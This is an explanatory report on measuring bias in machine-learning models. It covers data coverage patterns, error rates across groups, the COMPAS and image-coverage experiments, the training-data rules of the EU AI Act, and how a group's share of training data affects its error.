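# Representation gaps and calibration within groups as measures of model bias

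## Where bias can be measured between the data and the output

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to make predictions. Banks use such models to judge who will repay a loan, and doctors use them to read scans. A model can do well on average and still serve some people badly. One common reason is a representation gap, which is a shortage of training examples from a group the model will be used on, such as women over 60 or speakers of one dialect. A subgroup, or just group, is any set of people or cases that share one or more attributes.

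People look for bias at different stages between the data and the output. Some count the examples from each group in the data. Others test the trained model, either by checking whether its confidence is equally reliable for every group or by comparing its mistakes and decisions across groups. Developers may also put a filter between the model and the user to catch bad outputs. Each approach covers only part of the process, so it helps to go through the stages in order.

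### One loan application from start to finish

Suppose a lender wants to use records of past borrowers to predict who will repay. Each record is a training example, which pairs some facts about a person (income, credit history) with a label, here whether the person repaid. Before any learning starts, someone has already chosen which population to sample, which facts to record and what to use as the label, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*.

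The lender sets some of the records aside as test data. The model never learns from these, so its results on them give an estimate of how it will do with new people. The estimate is less reliable for groups that are scarce in the training data, because test data usually come from the same collection and those groups are scarce there too. Public benchmarks can have the same fault. Suresh and Guttag recount how commercial face-analysis systems of the late 2010s performed far worse on dark-skinned women. Two common benchmarks barely reflected this failure because only 7.4 and 4.4 percent of their images showed dark-skinned women. Developers have since tested on more balanced sets of faces, but the general problem remains, and *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, still lists unrepresentative benchmarks as a distinct source of bias.

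Once trained, the model takes in the facts about a new applicant and returns a score, also called its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to an outcome. Suppose the score for repayment is 0.83. To turn this into a decision, the lender needs a threshold, which should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives an example in which a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns. If p is the probability of repayment, lending pays on average only if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 6, or p is above 6/7, about 0.86. This lender would turn the applicant down, but a lender with smaller losses might approve the same person on the same score. Decisions therefore depend on both the lender's costs and the model's estimate, and a change in either can change statistics computed from those decisions.

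Finally, the applicant sees something on a screen, perhaps a short message that gives a reason. Before the message appears, a second program may check it and block or reword it.

A language model has similar stages. Its training examples are mostly text. Its score may be the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct, and its threshold may be a rule for when to answer and when to express uncertainty. The last stage is an output filter, a rule or second model that blocks, rewrites or refuses outputs before the user sees them.

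### Who can look at what

Counting examples requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. A developer could get full marks without disclosing the number of examples by age, sex or dialect, since the index gives credit for disclosing the mix of languages and subject areas in the data but has no indicator for those counts.

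Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California also has a disclosure law. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found only five summaries to assess by March 2026, four of them adequate. None of the five came from a leading developer; OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing that followed the required template. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that such mandates will bring accountability while the practices and reasoning behind the systems stay hidden. A more basic problem for measuring representation gaps is that a summary naming a dataset's sources does not show how many people over 60 are in it.

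Scores and decisions are easier to obtain. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) designed their checks to need only each person's score or decision, true outcome and group, noting that the training data behind a score are often not public. For example, the formula for American credit scores is proprietary, and it is not clear what outcome its makers trained it to predict. But the Federal Reserve published 2003 statistics on 174,047 people that link score, race and later payment record, and *Classification* uses them to compare how the score behaves across four racial groups without access to the training data.

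Using true outcomes to measure bias also has problems. The Federal Reserve's figures classify a person as a bad risk after a payment 90 or more days late, a collection account or a new public record, but there are other definitions of default. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Group labels may also be missing, especially for photographs. Guessing them with another model is risky when the group is rare. *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI* (Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh, 2024) reports tests of three gender classifiers on 3,000 face images, only 20 of which showed women. Each classifier labeled more than 96 percent of the faces correctly, but only 8 to 22 percent of the faces labeled female were actually of women, depending on the classifier.

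Anyone with an account can examine the displayed output, but it has passed through the filter and may differ from what the model first produced.

### Counting the errors in two groups

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,100 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows and records what the model would have decided.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves (true positive) | 720 | 42 |
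| Repaid, model refuses (false negative) | 80 | 18 |
| Defaulted, model approves (false positive) | 40 | 12 |
| Defaulted, model refuses (true negative) | 160 | 28 |
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Base rate of repayment | 80% | 60% |
| False negative rate (share of repayers refused) | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate (share of defaulters approved) | 20% | 30% |

A false positive occurs when the model predicts an outcome that does not happen, and a false negative occurs when it fails to predict an outcome that does. Here the outcome is repayment, so a false negative means turning away a borrower who would have repaid. If the lender were predicting default instead, the two names would swap, which *Classification* calls a frequent source of confusion. The model is right 86 percent of the time overall, but only 70 percent of the time in group B, compared with 88 percent in group A.

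The base rate is the fraction of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. (Some writers on datasets use the term differently. In *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021), equal base rates are equal numbers of examples from each group.) Base rates matter because they affect other measures by themselves. In group A, 95 percent of approved borrowers repay, compared with only 78 percent in group B. If the model had the same error rates in group B as in group A, it would approve 54 repayers and 8 defaulters in group B, and 87 percent of those approved would repay. The gap between the groups would shrink by about half, and the rest would be due to their different base rates.

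Group B's false positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 40 defaulters. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around its 30 percent rate runs from roughly 16 to 44 percent. Group A's rate of 20 percent falls inside that range, so the auditor cannot be sure from this test that the two rates differ. Having little data on a group can make a model worse for that group and also make the harm harder to prove.

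The eight numbers in the first four rows are enough for any comparison of error rates or approvals between the two groups. But the same numbers could result from thin training data, careless labels, or a group whose repayments are harder to predict from the facts on file. *Classification* makes the general point that criteria of this type usually cannot identify the cause of a disparity.

### Two things that people call bias

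In the sense relevant to representation gaps, a model is biased if it works less well for one group or if its output means something different for that group. The hypothetical lender's model is biased in both ways, because it makes more errors in group B and its approvals are a weaker sign of repayment in that group.

"Bias" is also commonly used to mean prejudice in the content of what a model writes, such as a story in which every nurse is a woman. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 research papers on bias in AI and found that 155 (82 percent) gave no working definition of it. By contrast, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, reserves "bias" for systematic skew with social weight, including stereotypes, and uses "uneven performance" for differences in quality between groups, languages or accents. The lender's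 problem is closer to uneven performance.

A model can avoid stereotypes and still perform worse for some groups. A voice assistant, for example, might never utter a stereotype and still mishear one accent far more often than another. Tests for prejudice are also poor substitutes for tests of performance, because they do not agree with one another. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten such tools on ten frontier models, looking first at gender and occupation. Eight tools detected bias. The other two, which use the most direct questions, found almost none because current models mostly give neutral answers to them. The eight tools' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). The direction of the bias depended on the format. Tools that forced a choice mostly showed bias in favour of women, while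 free writing leaned toward male stereotypes. Guey and colleagues think the tools measure different things. Their evidence fits that explanation better than noise, but with nine models in the ranking test, they do not call it proof. None of the ten tools counts training examples or compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

### Measuring a gap and closing it

Coverage, calibration within groups and post-hoc fairness metrics are measures, which produce a number without changing the system. Interventions change the data, the model, its thresholds or its outputs. They include collecting more data, filtering outputs, and post-processing, which changes a trained model's scores or thresholds without retraining it.

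People easily confuse measuring bias with correcting it, partly because one paper often covers both. Hardt and colleagues define a criterion, equal error rates across groups, and then show how to make almost any trained model meet it by setting different thresholds for different groups. In the lender example, a lower threshold for group B would turn some of its 18 false negatives into approvals, but would normally add to its 12 false positives as well. The two groups' false negative rates would move closer together, which is all that a looser version of the criterion measures. Their false positive rates, already 30 percent against 20, would normally move further apart. The training data would still contain the same number of people from group B, and the scores would rank them no more accurately. Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates makes the lender bear the cost of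 poor predictions, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The lender may well do so, but only if it can get the data and finds the cost worth paying.

Collecting more data is not always the right fix either. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and gives women lower ratings. He also collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones. An audit of errors could look similar in both cases, even though only the first engineer's problem was a representation gap.

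A gap in the data can also do little harm, so a low count indicates only a risk, and outcomes must be measured to find out whether the model performs worse there. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which models learn to tell whether a point lies inside or outside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around an ear, the models missed 54 percent of the cat's points in that area, against fewer than 5 percent overall. When they removed the points from an area far from the outline, performance there differed from the overall figure by only about 4 percent.

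When nobody can get more data, Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh propose warning users if a prediction concerns a kind of case that the data barely covers. Users then know about this limitation when they rely on the prediction, although the warning does not make the prediction more accurate.

The table sets out what each of the four main approaches requires.

| Approach | What it looks at | Training data needed? | True outcomes needed? | Group labels needed? | Measure or intervention |
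|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The number of examples from each group, against a chosen minimum | Yes | No | Yes | Measure |
| Calibration within groups | Whether a given score comes true equally often in every group, at the rate it states | No | Yes | Yes | Measure |
| Post-hoc fairness metrics | Error rates or rates of favourable decisions, by group, after training | No | For error rates, yes; for decision rates, no | Yes | Measure |
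| Output filters | Individual outputs, before the user sees them | No | No | Usually not | Intervention |

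## Coverage: how many examples of each group the training data holds

An auditor counting the examples from each group first has to decide which groups to count. A single attribute such as race or sex gives only a handful of groups, and one pass through the data counts them all. But everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a dataset can have plenty of women and plenty of people over 60 but very few women over 60. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) precisely defines coverage for such combinations and describes how to search through them.

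### Patterns and thresholds

A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and uses an X for each attribute that can take any value. With four yes/no attributes, the pattern X1X0 matches every record that has a 1 in second place and a 0 in fourth place. The coverage of a pattern P, written cov(P), is the number of records that match it. The auditor chooses a threshold τ, and P is covered if cov(P) ≥ τ and uncovered otherwise.

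The level of a pattern is the number of attributes it fixes. Changing one fixed attribute to X gives a more general pattern, called a parent. Everyone who matches a pattern also matches its parents, so making a pattern more specific never increases its coverage. If women over 60 are uncovered, so are rural women over 60, and listing both would be redundant. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look only for maximal uncovered patterns, which are those whose parents are all covered.

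Suppose a lender has 1,000 training records with three binary attributes (sex, age and place) and sets the threshold at 30.

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 400 | 120 |
| Men 60 or over | 96 | 24 |
| Women under 60 | 250 | 85 |
| Women 60 or over | 18 | 7 |

Each attribute can take either of two values or be left open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. All six groups that fix one attribute are covered; the smallest, people 60 or over, has 145 records. Of the twelve pairs, only older women are uncovered, with 25 records. Three of the eight full combinations also have fewer than 30, but two of those are subsets of older women, so they are not maximal. The third, rural older men, is maximal because older men (120), rural men (144) and rural older people (31) are all covered. The lender's data therefore has four uncovered patterns, two of which are maximal: older women and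 rural older men.

The maximum covered level summarizes this in one number, the highest level λ such that every maximal uncovered pattern has a level above λ. Before calculating it, a domain expert first removes patterns that are impossible, such as pregnant men, or that do not matter. Here the maximum covered level is 1. Five more records of older women would raise it to 2, but raising it to 3 would take 41 new records, 23 of them from rural older women.

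These results depend heavily on the threshold. If it is 25 instead of 30, older women as a whole are covered, but the list now contains three narrower groups: rural older men, older women in the city and rural older women. A more lenient threshold has made the list longer, so the number of maximal uncovered patterns is a poor score for comparing datasets. The level at which the patterns occur is more informative.

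Asudeh and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the user. They mention a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 and a 1976 textbook on sampling that recommends 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup. Those figures come from survey research, where the aim is usually to estimate an average. A model has to learn how the facts about a person relate to the outcome, and 30 examples may not be enough for that. Coverage also doesn't depend on the labels. Thirty older women who all repaid their loans would meet a threshold of 30, but the model would have no example of an older woman who defaulted.

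### Why the list can be enormous

With d yes/no attributes there are 3^d patterns, or about 3.5 billion for 20 attributes. A clever search can skip most of them, but no search can be fast in every case, because the list of maximal uncovered patterns can be exponentially long.

Asudeh and colleagues prove this with an artificial dataset. Take n people and n yes/no attributes, with n even, and let each person have a 1 on exactly one attribute, a different one for each person. Set the threshold at n/2 + 1. Any pattern that fixes a single 1 matches one person, so it is uncovered, and its only parent matches everybody. That gives n maximal uncovered patterns. Now consider patterns that fix only zeros. Each zero excludes one person, so a pattern with n/2 zeros matches n/2 people, one too few, while each of its parents matches n/2 + 1, which is just enough. Every way of choosing n/2 attributes out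 of n therefore gives another maximal uncovered pattern. For n = 4 the total is 4 + 6 = 10. For n = 40 it is about 138 billion, from a table with only 40 rows. (The paper puts the total above 2 to the power n, which is a slip, as the case n = 4 shows, but the growth is still exponential.)

Real data are usually easier to search, and the search can use the fact that coverage never rises as patterns get more specific. One of the paper's three algorithms starts with the most general pattern and works down. In the lender's data, once it finds only 25 older women, it doesn't need to count older women in the city or in rural areas. A second algorithm starts with the eight full combinations and works up, adding counts as it goes (18 + 7 = 25 older women). When it reaches a covered pattern, everything above that pattern must be covered too. The first algorithm is slow when most patterns are covered,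 and the second is slow when most are not. The third, DeepDiver, goes straight down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, climbs from there to a maximal one, and then discards everything above and below it.

In the 2018 tests on a million Airbnb listings, all three algorithms finished within two minutes for up to 17 attributes. Checking every pattern one by one never finished within the time limit. When DeepDiver searched only for gaps involving one or two attributes, it finished in about 10 seconds with 35 attributes.

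The results may be harder to interpret than to compute. With a threshold of 50, a sample of 1,000 listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Most of these fixed five or six attributes; only one fixed a single attribute, and fewer than 40 fixed two. Asudeh and colleagues would concentrate on the more general patterns because they consider a lack of Hispanic men worse than a lack of married Hispanic men under 20. That makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but an auditor who stopped at two attributes would miss the lender's rural older men.

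### The COMPAS records

COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica published records on people COMPAS had scored, and Asudeh and colleagues examined 6,889 of them by sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven kinds of marital status. There are 224 combinations of all four attributes, with an average of about 31 people in each.

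They set the threshold at 10. Every value of each individual attribute met it, so an audit of one attribute at a time would have found nothing wrong. But there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, of which 19 fixed two attributes, 23 fixed three and 23 fixed all four. One of the two-attribute patterns was widowed Hispanics. The data had only two, and both had reoffended several times. A model that generalized from those two cases would rate every widowed Hispanic as high risk. More likely, its predictions would be based on data about other people, which works only if widowed Hispanics behave like them.

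To find out how a gap affects predictions, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of simple questions. It used the same four attributes to predict whether someone had reoffended, a label the researchers derived from the number of prior offences. It was 76 percent accurate on a random test set. The data included exactly 100 Hispanic women, and the researchers set aside 20 of them for testing. They then added the other 80, 20 at a time, to training data that contained everyone who was not a Hispanic woman.

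With no Hispanic women in the training data, the tree was right about fewer than half of the 20. Accuracy for them improved as more were added and began to level off at around 40, which the researchers suggest could serve as a threshold. Overall accuracy stayed at 76 percent throughout, because Hispanic women make up only about 1.5 percent of the records. Even a rise of 30 percentage points in accuracy for them would raise the overall figure by less than half a point.

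A test on 20 women can reveal a large failure. Fewer than half right means at most 9 out of 20, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval for 9 runs from roughly 26 to 66 percent. That is well below 76 percent, so the tree almost certainly did worse on Hispanic women when it had never seen any, which is good evidence that the gap did harm. The experiment is weak evidence for any particular threshold, because each woman is worth five percentage points and the evidence for a bend at 40 could depend on one or two people. Using the same 20 women at every step removes some of the noise, though they may still be unusual. Reliably telling an accuracy of 65 percent from one of 75 percent would take more than 300 women in each of two separate tests.

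The results also give a reason to doubt that one threshold suits every group. When all the women in the "other races" category were removed from the training data, accuracy for them was 39 percent. When the men in that category were removed instead, accuracy for the men was 59 percent. Both groups had a coverage of zero, but the men apparently had more in common with the people who remained. Coverage only counts a group's examples, and how that count affects the group's errors is a large subject of its own.

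### Choosing whom to add

One new record can help fill several gaps at once, so recruiting separately for each would be wasteful. Finding the smallest set of additions is NP-hard, meaning no known method is both fast and exact in every case. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the profile that fills the most remaining gaps. They tried it on the COMPAS data with a target of level 2, after ruling out unknown marital status and anyone under 20 who was not single. The method selected five profiles, including widowed Hispanics between 20 and 40 and divorced people of other races.

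The price per record can also be misleading when the goal is to collect more records of one group. The survey of representation bias by Shahbazi and colleagues gives an example with two data sources. One charges 2 per record and is 20 percent female, while the other charges 3 and is 40 percent female. A record of a woman therefore costs 10 on average from the first source and 7.50 from the second.

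Copying the records of the lender's 25 older women would double their count but add no new information about older women. The survey also describes SMOTE, a method that creates artificial records from existing members of a small group and their nearest neighbors in it. These records differ from the originals but still come from the same few people. A coverage figure is therefore easier to interpret if it counts distinct people and synthetic records are reported separately.

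### Enough examples, the right share or equal numbers

A dataset has adequate coverage when it holds enough examples of every group. People often call such a dataset "representative", but in this report representativeness means that each group's share of the data matches its share of the population. Balance means that the groups are of similar size. Shahbazi and colleagues compare balance with coverage using a dataset of 1,000 men and women. If the smaller group must be at least 80 percent as large as the other, the dataset needs at least 445 women, whereas a coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100 women.

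The table applies all three ideas to a group that makes up 2 percent of the population, with a threshold of 30.

| Dataset | Examples of the group | Representative? | Covered? | Balanced against everyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at random | About 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 100,000 people at random | About 2,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,000 people, half from the group | 500 | No | Yes | Yes |
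| 40 people, half from the group | 20 | No | No | Yes |

Shahbazi and colleagues consider balance a stronger guarantee than coverage, though harder to achieve. The last row shows an exception, since a small dataset can be perfectly balanced and still have too few examples of every group.

Coverage and representativeness can conflict. If a lender recruits extra people from a group that makes up 2 percent of its customers, it improves coverage of that group but makes its data less representative. Averages over the data then no longer describe its customers unless the lender weights the records to compensate. For a small group, only a large random sample achieves both goals, and it is often the most expensive option.

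(In conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one, "coverage" has an unrelated meaning: how often the set contains the true answer.)

### Ages, distances and image embeddings

Patterns are built from categories, so an auditor who wants to include age must divide it into bands. If one band covers everyone aged 60 and over, people aged 59 and 60 belong to different groups, while people aged 60 and 90 belong to the same one. Moving the boundary can create or remove a gap without any change in the data.

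Shahbazi and colleagues describe an alternative based on distance. The auditor rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, then picks a radius ρ and a number k. A point is covered if at least k training examples lie within ρ of it. In their example, the attributes are weekly hours and years of experience, the radius is 0.1, and k is 2. This gives a map of the uncovered regions without dividing the attributes into bands. An exact algorithm can draw this map for two attributes. With more attributes, the exact method becomes impractical, so the auditor has to test random points and learn the shape of the uncovered region from them.

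The definition also becomes harder to use as the number of attributes grows. With two attributes, a circle of radius 0.1 covers about 3 percent of the space, so if the data were spread evenly, about 64 examples would be enough for any point away from the edges to have an average of two within that radius. With ten attributes, reaching the same average would require nearly 8 billion examples. Real data cluster, which helps, but an auditor would still have to enlarge the radius to find any neighbors, and at some point those neighbors are no longer similar.

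Image embeddings make this problem worse. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a trained network computes so that similar images get similar lists. An auditor could look for regions that contain few images, but two photographs may be close because of their lighting or background rather than the people in them. The network may also have been trained on data with the same gaps, and then it may be bad at telling apart the faces the auditor is concerned about. Sparse regions are a good place to start, but someone still has to check who or what is in them.

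### Images without group labels

Classifiers are unreliable at guessing missing labels for rare groups, but paying people to label every image instead is expensive for a large collection.

Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, found a cheaper way to use human judgment. They show workers up to 50 images at once and ask whether the set contains at least one woman. A "no" eliminates the whole set with one question. After a "yes", they split the set in two and ask again. They stop when they have found enough women to reach the threshold, or when too few images remain to reach it. The method helps most with rare groups. Proving that a group is uncovered means ruling out nearly the whole collection, and when the group is rare, many large sets contain none of its members.

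They tried this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using images of 215 women and 1,307 men and a threshold of 50. The method took 71 to 75 questions, compared with 284 to 386 when workers saw one image at a time. Three workers answered each question. Of the 660 answers, 1.36 percent were wrong, and the workers earned $44.10 in total. In simulations, the method needed the most questions when the group's size was close to the threshold, but never more than 6 percent of the number of images.

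Classifiers sometimes reduce the work of measuring coverage if people check their predictions. On one set of faces, 99.5 percent of those a classifier labeled female were female, and checking its output took 14 questions instead of 80. But on a set of 3,000 faces with 200 women, starting from a classifier's predictions took 69 to 97 questions, compared with 51 without a classifier. An auditor cannot know in advance which case applies, so Mousavi and colleagues first have workers label a sample.

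Two further experiments in the paper again show that the number of examples of a group is a poor guide to the size of the harm. In both, one group had a coverage of zero in the training data. A network trained to recognize closed eyes from 26,480 images of people without glasses was right 91.5 percent of the time overall but 81 percent of the time for people with glasses. Another, trained to recognize gender using only white faces, was just 1 point less accurate on Black faces. In each case, adding images of the missing group narrowed the gap.

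Crowdworkers labeling a photograph can judge only how the person looks to them, which may not match how that person identifies. A majority vote does not correct a mistake that most workers make. Many attributes, such as first language or illness, do not show in a photograph.

### Text by unknown authors

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where the author's age, sex and background are usually unknown. The author's language is easier to identify because it is visible in the text.

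A language can have a lot of text in the training data, however, even if few of its speakers wrote any of it. In a collection of a trillion words, a language with a 0.01 percent share still has 100 million words. That is far above any threshold in this section, but the words could come from a few hundred prolific authors or from machine-translated product pages. The number of authors is a closer measure of how many people are covered than the number of words or documents, but it is also the hardest of the three to obtain. Coverage by country is just as hard to measure, because a .com address doesn't show where the author lives, and a page about Nigerian farmers may be written by someone who has never met one.

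Dialects present the same difficulty as rare faces. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 documents are in a certain dialect, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 documents correctly and 999 incorrectly, so the auditor would count 1,089 documents in the dialect, almost eleven times the true number. Only 8 percent of those would actually be in the dialect. Many speakers of a dialect also write in the standard language, so even a perfect detector would miss much of what they wrote.

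For web text, coverage of languages can be estimated only roughly at best, and nobody can measure coverage of most groups of people. An auditor can still recruit speakers of a dialect and test how well the model works for them, but the result would not reveal the cause of any gap.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes close to making coverage a legal duty, but it sets no minimum number of examples. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. In the wording adopted in 2024, training and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable, for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers must assess how much data they need, examine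 the data for possible biases, and identify gaps that would keep them from complying with the Act.

The law's wording combines two ideas that the definitions above separate. "Representative" suggests that each group's share of the data should match its share of the population, while "sufficiently" and the duty to identify gaps suggest that each group needs enough examples. A random sample of 1,000 people with only 20 from a small group is statistically representative, but that would be a weak defence for a provider whose system then failed the group. Falling below a threshold of 30 examples does not by itself break the law, though.

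Technical standards could make the duty more concrete, but most are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management. The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

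The amendment also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. Counting examples by race requires records of race, which European data protection law restricts as a special category, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation. (Age and sex are not in that category, so counting women over 60 does not require an exception.) Previously, Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to look for bias. A new Article 4a, which already applies, extends the permission to organizations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, is inadequate for the task. They may not share it with anyone else, and they must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

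For high-risk providers, Article 4a refers to the duties in Article 10(2) to examine data for biases (point (f)) and to address them (point (g)), but not to the duty to identify data gaps (point (h)). A provider that wants to count its training examples by race would therefore probably have to justify the count as a search for bias and show that it was strictly necessary. Developers of general-purpose language models can also use the wider permission, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

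## How a group's share of the training data changes the errors made on it

In the COMPAS experiment, accuracy for Hispanic women rose quickly with the first few dozen examples and then began to level off. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) propose a formula for such curves and use it to calculate what share of the training data each group should get.

### Three parts of a group's error

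Suppose a training set has n examples, of which n_g come from group g. The formula for the model's error on that group is roughly

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

The first part, the group term, shrinks only when the developer adds examples from the group. The value of σ² reflects how much the model has to learn from the group's own members, and p reflects how fast it learns. Doubling the group's examples halves the term if p is 1, but halving it takes four times as many examples if p is 0.5. The second part, the shared term, shrinks with every added example, whichever group it comes from. The last part, δ, is the error that remains however many examples of the same kind the developer adds.

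In the lender's data, a higher income might make repayment more likely for everyone, so the model can learn this from any borrower's record. But if older women repay more often than other people with the same income, the model can learn the size of that difference only from older women's records. Rolf and colleagues derive the formula exactly for a simple case like this, a linear model in which two groups share every slope but start from different levels. The error is the noise in the outcomes multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g plus an amount that depends on the number of features divided by n. The 1 represents error that more data can't remove, 1/n_g comes from estimating the group's own level, and the rest comes from estimating the shared slopes.

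At one extreme, a developer trains a separate model for each group, so the shared term disappears and data from other groups don't help. At the other, group membership makes no difference to the prediction, so the group term disappears and a group can be scarce in the training data with little harm. The gender classifier trained without any Black faces was probably close to the second extreme, since it was only 1 point less accurate on them.

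The formula applies only once a group has a minimum number of examples, which Rolf and colleagues set at between 50 and 2,500 depending on the dataset. Above that minimum, the error curve falls smoothly, so there is no obvious place to set a coverage threshold.

### The best share for a minority

Suppose the developer can afford a fixed number of examples and wants the lowest possible error over the whole population. Overall error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the population, γ_g. Since the total is fixed, changing the mix affects only the group terms. One more example from group g reduces overall error by an amount proportional to γ_g σ_g² / α_g^(p+1), where α_g is the group's share of the training data. At the best mix this gain must be the same for every group, because otherwise it would pay to swap an example from one group for an example from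 another. It follows that

α_g is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If a minority makes up 10 percent of the population and has the same σ² as the majority, with p = 1, the exponent is 1/2. The minority's and majority's shares of the training data should then be in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, which makes the minority 25 percent of the data. The table shows the group terms for 1,000 examples if σ² is 10.

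| Minority's share of training data | Group term, minority | Group term, majority | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 10% (its population share) | 10.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 25% (the best share) | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Raising the minority's share of the training data from 10 to 25 percent cuts its error term by more than half and raises the majority's by a fifth. The minority's term changes more because adding data helps a group most when it has few examples. Splitting the data equally between the two groups is no worse overall than matching their shares of the population, and it makes their error terms equal.

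The minority's best share of the training data depends on σ² and p. If p is 0.5, the best share falls to about 19 percent. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, it rises to 40 percent. Matching the minority's share of the population would be best only if the minority's σ² were one ninth of the majority's.

Rolf and colleagues prove that when σ² is the same for every group, any group no larger than average should get at least its population share of the training data. Some larger groups should too. For example, if four groups make up 68, 30, 1 and 1 percent of the population and p = 1, their best shares of the training data are about 52, 35, 6 and 6 percent.

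Under this model, even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should collect more than a proportional share of the data from small groups. People sometimes defend collecting little data on minorities because small groups hardly affect the average, but that defence usually fails here. The result assumes that p is the same for every group and that an example costs the same whichever group it comes from.

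### Is the data then unrepresentative?

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the way to fix inaccurate outcomes is to use a more representative sample or a more robust model, and that research on fair machine learning aims at the opposite. They mainly criticize methods that make groups' outcomes more alike than they are in reality. But the same objection could apply to enlarging a minority's share of the data, because a training set that is 25 percent minority no longer matches a population that is 10 percent minority.

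Training data and test data can have different compositions. In the formula of Rolf and colleagues, α_g is group g's share of the training set and γ_g is its share of the population on which the model will be judged. A training share of 25 percent gives the lowest error on a representative test, so here an unrepresentative training set produces a more accurate model than a representative one would.

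The test set doesn't have to match the population either. An auditor can test 500 people from each group, which gives a much more precise error rate for the minority than 100 people would, and then average the two rates with weights of 10 and 90 percent. (This does not work for measures that compare people across groups, such as how well the model ranks everyone.)

The objection is stronger in two situations. The first is when a model cannot tell which group a person belongs to. If 80 percent of the majority and 60 percent of the minority repay, 78 percent of the population repays but only 75 percent of the enlarged training set does, so the scores may be too low on average. The lender can correct this by weighting each minority record by 0.4 and each majority record by 1.2, but this loses some of the benefit of the larger minority share. It can also adjust the scores afterwards using a representative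 sample.

The other situation is careless recruiting. The calculation assumes the extra examples are a random sample of the minority. If the lender recruits all the additional older women from one wealthy suburb, the data will include more older women but may represent older women in general less well than before.

### Five datasets with the total held fixed

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, each split into two groups. The models predicted whether the subject of a photo moves by air or by land (animals and vehicles), whether a skin lesion was malignant (patients under 55 and patients 55 or over), what rating a reader gave a book (history and fantasy), whether a student earned a certificate in an online course (less and more educated students), and whether a person earned over $50,000 (women and men). The researchers kept the size of each training set fixed and varied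 one group's share from 0 to 100%.

Overall error on the photos rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training set. Overall error on the skin lesions rose sharply when fewer than 20 percent of the images came from older patients. The other three datasets were less sensitive to the mix, although the best mix always included some of each group.

Between the extremes, changing the training mix barely changed overall error but could change each group's own error a lot. A developer therefore has a wide range of mixes with similar overall accuracy to choose from, including ones that help the group the model serves worse. Good overall accuracy is also weak evidence that the mix was sensible.

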